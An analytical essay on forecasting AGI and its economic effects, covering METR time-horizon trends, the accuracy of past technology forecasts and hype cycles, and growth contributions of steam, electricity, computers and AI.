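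The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a shift that large moves a projected date by only about five months. One untested possibility is that METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

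Doublings in time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems took 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to cross most of the easy stretch, then 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours. If Fithian is right, the recent acceleration is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart, though his result can't show whether the stretch beyond 16 hours is easy or hard.

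### Why a month-long time horizon would not be AGI

METR gives several reasons why even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do everyone's job. The times it uses for human performance are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what somebody who knows the project would need. Its tasks mostly involve software and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Even within METR's own tasks, a horizon doesn't cleanly separate those a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

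In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. The bar does make a large difference to the length of tasks that models are counted as able to complete. But METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent, so a higher bar mainly makes the forecast date later.

Davidson defines AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task, so its arrival date depends on the abilities that lag. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons grow at the same rate in every field, a field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. The delay could be much longer if some abilities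 don't follow the trend at all.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, begins to test this with METR's newest measurements, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential progress in some abilities and weaker results on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tests, but deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, and companies can't easily train a model to do it without an automatic way to check the answers.

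The software results also may not carry over to real software work. Forecasters have tried to extend METR's chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR had measured, each doubling of the 80 percent time horizon went with a rise of about five points on the index. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used a similar index, internal to Anthropic, to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between index score and time horizon holds beyond the range METR could check.

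Naam compares such projections with records of AI systems at work inside AI companies. He finds that the systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the index are 33 and 41 times longer. If both trends grew at the same pace, a 33-fold gap would be five doublings, or a delay of 20 months. Naam argues that they don't, and that the task length for 80 percent success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections.

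The figures for longer tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look less discouraging. Estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rises from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which implies a doubling time of less than seven months at that level of success. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding on 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent in writing the code that serves models to users. Taken with Naam's comparison, these figures suggest that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI does reliably in real research, but that its real abilities are also growing quickly.

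### Whether the trend will last

METR fitted several curves to data from models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first, so a good fit to past data doesn't show when the growth will end.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. While it used a small part of the computing budget, companies could expand it much faster than the budget itself, but they can't keep doing that once it uses a large part.

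The computation available for training is limited. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and identifies electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. Money may also run short. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, the run five years later costs $243 billion. Running the models is also becoming expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would raise this to about $780,000 a day.

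None of this rules out several more years of fast growth, and doublings every four months would reach the working month in a little over a year. AI might also help overcome the limits by making research more productive. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether this is already happening. Luisa Rodriguez explains the results in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

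The study led several prominent forecasters to move their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reviews their revisions and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the study as a sign that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one.

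The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the 80 percent figure, including much of the evidence METR found most convincing. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment that also suggests a smaller contribution from AI. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training 33 times faster. The best two models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the budget above which human researchers were better value was at most $3,300. Those models were older than the ones Anthropic was using in October, and the volunteers had probably already found the easier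 improvements.

Halving the four-month doubling time to reflect METR's conclusion would count some of the same acceleration twice, and it would predict that horizons reach a working month within eight months of the 12-hour measurement. AI systems built since October 2025 already benefited from whatever help AI gave their developers, and their horizons are part of the recent trend.

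## Checking AI promises against technologies that underdelivered

Projections of time horizons suggest that AGI could be close. A common reply is that people have made similar promises about many technologies that underdelivered. A forecaster can quantify this reply by listing past technologies that drew comparable promises and counting how many arrived, how many arrived on time, and how many had the promised effect. The counts suggest how much to discount someone else's confident forecast of AGI, though they don't produce a date for it.

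People often lump together technologies that never worked, technologies that came late, and technologies that worked while their investors lost money. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) gives two examples of the last kind. In nineteenth-century Britain, many people, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, bought railway shares in a bubble that ended in a crash. The railway companies then used the capital they had raised to build lines across the country. After the crash of 2000, 135 large dot-com companies failed, but telecoms firms had already laid fibre-optic cable that became the infrastructure of today's internet. A forecaster who counts either case as a failure will underestimate how likely new technologies are to arrive.

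A crash can still delay a technology that needs more money. AI companies have been spending more every year, so a collapse in their share prices could well postpone AGI, but it wouldn't be evidence that AGI is impossible.

### Counts based on Gartner's hype cycle

Most attempts to count hyped technologies use lists from the research firm Gartner, which since 1995 has placed new technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner says that innovations often take three to five years to go through the cycle and that some drop out.

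In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed old hype cycle charts to see what had become of the technologies on them. The Economist extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough of disappointment, six in ten never recover. Dahlen (2025), a blogger and a much weaker source, says that 31 percent of technologies at the peak become mainstream.

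The one-fifth figure understates how often hyped technologies succeed, because it excludes the many that come into wide use without entering the trough. If 40 percent of the technologies in the trough recover, and these make up a fifth of the total, then about half of all the technologies entered the trough. The other half includes an unknown number of successes, so the two figures don't establish that a hyped technology has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success.

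The stages are also largely a matter of opinion, since Gartner places each technology by its own judgment. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from later charts, and that smartphones appeared on the recovering part of the curve in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak.

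AI's own position on the curve is just as doubtful. Tech Brew (2020) suggested that AI might be sinking into the trough in June 2020, the month OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. According to 404 Media, Gartner placed generative AI past its peak in June 2024. Later, a Gartner analyst quoted in The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* said many company bosses were sliding into the trough, while about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* found strong growth in generative AI rather than a boom and bust.

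Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about AGI. Technologies on Gartner's lists count as successes if they become mainstream, which chatbots have already done. The later history of 3D printing or cloud computing has little bearing on whether chatbots' successors will do virtually any cognitive task.

### How successes drop off the list

People tend to call a technology "hyped" after it has failed. When one succeeds, they forget that the early excitement ever seemed excessive. For example, Comms Business' *Gartner’s 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies* reports that Gartner had cloud computing, e-books and internet television at the peak of inflated expectations that year. All three are now ordinary products, and The Economist says that cloud computing rose "with no euphoria and no bust".

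Three examples out of 1,650 can't establish a success rate, but they show the problem with compiling a list from memory. Such a list will include disappointments like Web3, carbon nanotubes and a 3D printer in every home, and leave out successes like cloud computing. To avoid this, a forecaster needs a list written before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Kahn and Wiener's list from 1967

The best-known list of this kind is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They named a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the predictions.

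*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how each judge independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, while those that hadn't happened yet got a 3. The two lowest grades were for forecasts that were wrong or baffling. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 percent passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive business use of computers. Among the worst were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

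The result depends somewhat on how strict the judge is. Hines, an academic futurist who graded the list himself, found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 percent had come close, so counting the near misses would raise the success rate to 74 percent.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a "great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90 to 95 percent of the innovations would arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

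About 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than about 50 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a new technology today might cut that to about 45 percent if the reference class were the whole list, but only to 80 percent if it were computing and communication. The 80 percent figure is less reliable because it rests on fewer cases. The hundred forecasts average eleven per field, and regrading two forecasts in a field that size would move its rate by 18 percentage points.

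Other evidence suggests that computing is easier to forecast. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than the rest, though their data couldn't explain why. Kay, discussing Kahn and Wiener's book, argues that electronics was the only area where projecting past trends in 1966 would have underestimated the pace of change. Discounting every technological promise by the same amount would therefore have made the computing forecasts worse.

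Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could see where they were heading. The same trends help forecast AGI only if they are enough to produce it. In that case AGI resembles the business use of computers, but if it also needs a discovery that nobody knows how to make, it may have more in common with hibernation.

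*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so past disappointments don't show that it is safer to bet on nothing changing. Accuracy by subject ranged from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent in the best of Wise's 18 fields, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

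### AI's own record

Forecasts of human-level AI have done much worse than other forecasts about computing. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems of machine intelligence in a summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

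Disappointment twice led to a collapse in funding, known as an AI winter. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill published a damning review of the field in 1973, and the government cut most of its support. Around 1990, companies lost interest in expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules), and funding collapsed again. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known claims about AI, including the one made at Dartmouth, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident.

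*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, which people still repeat.

That finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that one column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala read it as recording who was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for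 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. Futurists' predictions were similar to the AGI group's.

Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed, if "human-level" means what Davidson means by AGI. That makes the success rate zero for human-level AI, compared with about 45 percent for technology in general and 80 percent for computing. A forecaster who believes that narrower reference classes are always better would have to use the zero rate.

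But the fact that none of these predictions has come true is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. They all concern the same event, so every prediction that comes due before it must fail, and the count would still be zero the day before AGI arrived. The failures also don't justify lowering Davidson's estimate, which already accounts for the years without AGI. They are a better reason to distrust confident dates, including dates in the distant future.

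The famous predictions are probably misleading even as a record of what researchers believed, since bold claims get more attention. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most correctly thought that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2014.

Self-driving cars are a more recent broken promise, and they show how much the verdict can depend on its timing. In 2016 several carmakers said they would have cars that needed no driver, at least in some places, by 2021. Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending over $10 billion. But by spring 2025, Alphabet's Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. A forecaster might have called the technology a failure in 2022, but by 2025 it looked more like one that had arrived late and only in certain cities,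 at great cost to some of its investors.

### A sceptical forecast for 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer was one of the people who doubted the carmakers in 2016. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4 percent. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges thought the chance of AGI by then was between about 10 and 45 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten things that all have to happen, instead of counting past technologies, and estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Under their strict requirements, AI has to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies have to deploy it at scale by 2043.

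| Step | Their estimate | Situation in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Much better systems, but still weak at some kinds of judgement |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Works best where a program can check the answers |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Many software tasks already cost less than this |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Still among the tightest limits on growth |
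| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | Not derailed so far |

Multiplying the ten estimates gives 0.4 percent. The five possible derailments alone cut the chance to 38 percent, and more than sixteen years remain in which one could happen.

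The estimate for running costs lowers the total the most, and it has held up the least well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that AGI will probably need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. That is at least a million times Moravec's estimate. AI systems now complete software tasks that take people hours while using far less computing power than this, so the brain seems a poor guide to how much computing power at least some skilled work needs. But the work that AI still can't do might need much more.

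If the two steps about algorithms and learning are treated as certain, which is generous, the total rises only to 1.7 percent. Raising the chance of low running costs to 80 percent then brings it to 8 percent, and leaving out robots, which AGI in Davidson's sense doesn't need, brings it to 14 percent. If AGI only has to exist, and enough chips and power to spread it through the economy are no longer required, the total is 30 percent. Much of the disagreement with more optimistic forecasters is therefore about what has to happen by 2043.

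Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. They defend the method by arguing that the steps don't depend on any particular route to AGI and that each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Still, small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Moving each of their ten estimates halfway to certainty would raise the answer to 12 percent, thirty times their result.

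### Evidence from 2026

Progress on AI benchmarks has repeatedly beaten forecasts. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict what the best score would be a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13 percent, and the best system scored 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts on AI, said in 2026 that, based on recent benchmark results, its median expert still appears to be substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who had lowered the experts' predictions to correct for hype would have been even further off.

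The business results have been much less impressive. According to 404 Media, Gartner reported in June 2024 that generative AI had in most cases yet to deliver the expected business value. More than two years later, Gartner (2026) still describes AI investment as strong but the value companies get from it as uneven.

Uneven results can still include large gains at some companies, and technologies that eventually succeeded have often taken a long time to show up in company results. For now, there is a better case for discounting promises about AI's economic effects than promises about its future capabilities. Wise found a similar difference in the predictions from 1890 to 1940, which were significantly less accurate about new technologies' effects than about the technologies themselves.

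## Estimating economic impact from general-purpose technologies

Economists usually estimate AI's economic effects from those of earlier general-purpose technologies, especially steam, electricity and information technology. At their peak, these added about 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points a year to growth, but the gains took decades to arrive.

### Whether AI belongs in the class

The three criteria for a general-purpose technology (it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further inventions) come from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995).

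AI is improving, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. Steam engines improved far more slowly. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), the coal they burned to produce a given amount of power fell from about 30 pounds before James Watt's engine to 2 pounds in the early twentieth century.

AI also seems to help with further inventions. Programmers build products on AI models, and Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that AI could make research more productive.

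The spread of AI is harder to judge. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but occasional use is very different from running a business on them, and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, considers AI's practical application in the economy to be at an early stage. Steam would have failed a test of widespread use for a century, since mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870 and farms used virtually none. The criteria are therefore more useful for identifying a general-purpose technology in hindsight than early on. Some economists doubt that AI is one. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* proposes treating AI as a large technical system, a term historians use for networks such as power grids, whose parts have to grow together.

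### What steam, electricity and computers did

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses growth accounting to compare steam, electricity and computers. The main part of the calculation multiplies the growth rate of the stock of new equipment by the share of national income that its owners earned from it. The stock of American computer hardware grew by 28.8 percent a year from 1974 to 1990 and its owners earned 1 percent of national income from it, so it contributed about 0.29 percentage points a year to growth. The stock of British steam engines grew by 5 percent a year in the late eighteenth century, but its owners earned only 0.1 percent of national income from it, so it contributed 0.005 points. Crafts then adds the gains from making the equipment more cheaply and, for electricity, an estimate of the gains from redesigned factories.

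| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

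The steam figures, which include railways, come from Crafts's 2003 paper and the others from his 2001 paper.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon, since even before 1995 computers contributed far more than steam ever did. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Without the adjustment, the computer figures before 1995 would be a little under 0.2 points lower, at about the level of electricity.

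Crafts estimates that Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity, and that electricity took about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. For computers, the lag depends on the starting point. The productivity boom of the late 1990s began 50 years after the first general-purpose digital computer but only 24 years after the first microprocessor. The starting point matters for AI too, since a 40-year lag would have ended in 1996 if counted from the Dartmouth meeting but would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

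In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the analysis to 31 technologies and reports an average of 41 years. These averages include the time a technology took to reach poor countries, so they probably overstate the delay in the country that invented it. They also measure when countries started using a technology, which can be long before it raises productivity much.

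Both studies find that newer technologies have spread faster, but faster spread might not mean that countries use them intensively sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

Forecasters can easily misuse the contributions in the table by adding them to the current growth rate. These contributions measure how much growth came through a technology, but some of that growth would have happened anyway, because people would have invested in something else. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. Recent growth also already includes the contribution of computers. If that contribution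 is fading, AI could contribute as much as computers once did without raising the current growth rate.

### Why the gains came late

In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines, so owners arranged the machines around it. When electricity came, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and productivity barely improved, as History News Network describes. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and let workers start and stop them as needed, which required new training and new contracts.

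*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990), the paper that made this comparison famous, explains that factories took so long to adapt to electricity because it was unprofitable to replace those that still worked (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). In Crafts's figures, factory redesign accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.98 points that electricity contributed in the 1920s.

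Crafts (2003), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*, thinks steam's economic impact was delayed because early steam power was expensive, and that reorganisation probably had little to do with it. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power was often cheaper. Engineers had to develop reliable high-pressure engines before the cost fell to £8 in 1870.

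Some of these causes of delay apply to AI much more than others. AI is improving quickly, and a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. It also runs on computers that businesses already own, so they have little old machinery to wear out before they can adopt it. These differences remove much of what held back steam and some of what held back electricity. But a hospital or an insurance company still has to decide who checks the AI's work, who is liable for its mistakes, and which jobs to redesign. AI doesn't obviously make those decisions faster than they were in the 1920s, unless it can also take over much of the reorganising.

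Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall. Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. Statisticians now see 100 workers making 90 units, because the redesign, though valuable, doesn't count as output. If the new methods later raise production to 120 units, statisticians see a large gain but not the investment that produced it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this dip and recovery *The Productivity J-Curve*. They estimate that counting the hidden investments that went with computers would have put American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017.

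A study that Crafts cites provides some direct evidence for this. It found that in industries using information technology, productivity grew more slowly while companies were investing heavily in it, and faster a good while afterwards.

The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude much from weak productivity figures in AI's early years. However, it isn't evidence that a boom is coming, since money wasted on useless AI projects would cause the same initial dip. A better test would be whether the companies that reorganised first have since outperformed similar companies that didn't.

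### Acemoglu's estimate and how to get ten times more

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu starts from the tasks that AI could do instead of projecting past technologies forward. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving on them.

Acemoglu takes the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20 percent by economic value, from a study of what language models could help with. He then assumes, based on a study of computer vision, that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. In experiments with writing and customer support, AI saved an average of about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the total saving on the affected tasks is about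 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year.

*AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with inputs from other studies and gets 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The right-hand column below uses round inputs that reproduce this median.

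| Input | Acemoglu | To reach Aghion and Bunel's median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

These differences are all plausible. Most of the tenfold gap comes from different estimates of how many tasks AI can help with and how many of those are worth the expense, and both numbers should grow as AI gets better and cheaper. Acemoglu's inputs roughly describe the systems of 2023. AI can now do many software tasks that were beyond those systems, and more cheaply than a person, so his figures for exposure and profitability look too low, at least for software. His figure for savings could be too high. Acemoglu points out that the experiments involved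 fairly easy tasks with clear measures of success, and he lowers his total to about 0.5 percent to allow for harder ones.

Aghion and Bunel also estimate the effect directly from history. They calculate that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade if it follows electricity in the 1920s or computers in the late 1990s. But those were each technology's best years. The same method would give about 0.6 points using electricity's whole record from 1899 to 1929, and almost nothing using steam before 1830. Their estimate therefore assumes that AI's best decade is about to begin, so AI would have to reach that stage much faster than steam or electricity did.

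Crafts's figures for total factor productivity alone, which exclude investment in equipment, provide a benchmark for the two task-based estimates. Steam added 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1830 and 1850, and the production of computers and related equipment added 0.77 points a year from 1996 to 2001. Acemoglu's forecast for AI is slightly above the figure for steam, and Aghion and Bunel's median is close to the figure for computers.

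### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can learn much about extinction from reference classes, but they use general-purpose technologies as a reference class for AI's economic impact. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI's economic effects will take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Their view allows for large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

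Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly people, companies and laws change. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that appeared to work well, but outside researchers found it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

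Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply argues that AI is spreading unusually fast because doctors, lawyers and programmers can start using it without waiting for their employers to reorganise. More importantly, it argues that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop AI from speeding up research inside the companies that build it.

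The two sides disagree less about history than this suggests. Later in 2025, several of them wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about when AGI will arrive, which a list of past general-purpose technologies can't settle.

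Evidence from 2026 so far gives some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic already rely heavily on their own products, while Gartner found that other businesses get uneven value from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this pattern, but their critics also expect the important effects to begin at AI companies.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much AI could be contributing to the economy. Yearly sales of $100 billion are about a third of one percent of American GDP, close to the 0.4 percent of national income that steam engines earned in Britain between 1800 and 1830. Sales would have to reach about $1 trillion to match the 3.3 percent that information technology earned from 1974 to 1990. AI's share could grow much faster than steam's did, and customers may gain far more than they pay. Still, even very rapid growth in AI use has a limited effect on total output while AI is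 a small part of the economy.

Productivity statistics can't yet show whether Acemoglu or his critics are right. His estimated effect of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary data revisions. An effect of 0.68 points should become visible after several years, but the J-curve could hide it at first. A forecaster will probably learn more in the next few years from how many working hours AI takes over in ordinary companies, and whether those companies then produce more.

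### Technologies that do research or replace labour

The main objection to the whole reference class is that AI might eventually do nearly all kinds of work, including research, while steam engines, motors and computers each took over only some.

The industrial revolution offers some evidence about what happens when research methods change. Crafts argues that its essence was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run but didn't cause rapid productivity growth at first. AI could follow the same pattern. But the new methods of the eighteenth century still needed human inventors, whose number grew slowly, while a company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers.

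Faster research could have a large effect compared with the estimates above. Suppose research currently raises total factor productivity by 1 percent a year, and AI doubles what all researchers achieve. If growth doubles as a result, AI adds one percentage point a year, about fourteen times Acemoglu's estimate, which excludes faster research. This is only an illustration, since much research depends on slow experiments and companies still have to adopt the results. METR's evidence of faster progress concerns AI research, where experiments run on computers, and is of little use for predicting progress in medicine or materials.

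Acemoglu's formula is an approximation for small changes, so it also stops working if AI replaces labour in general. If AI did every task and made labour free, the formula would give a productivity gain of 57 percent, which is labour's share of costs. But an economy that could make the same goods for 43 percent of the cost would have more than doubled its productivity, even before anyone used the savings to build more machines.

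The record on jobs depends on the same assumption. Earlier technologies displaced many workers, but they also created new kinds of work, such as operating telephones and designing software. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and Kishtainy credits it with much of the rise in wages during the twentieth century. AGI in Davidson's sense would be able to do most office jobs, including the new ones.

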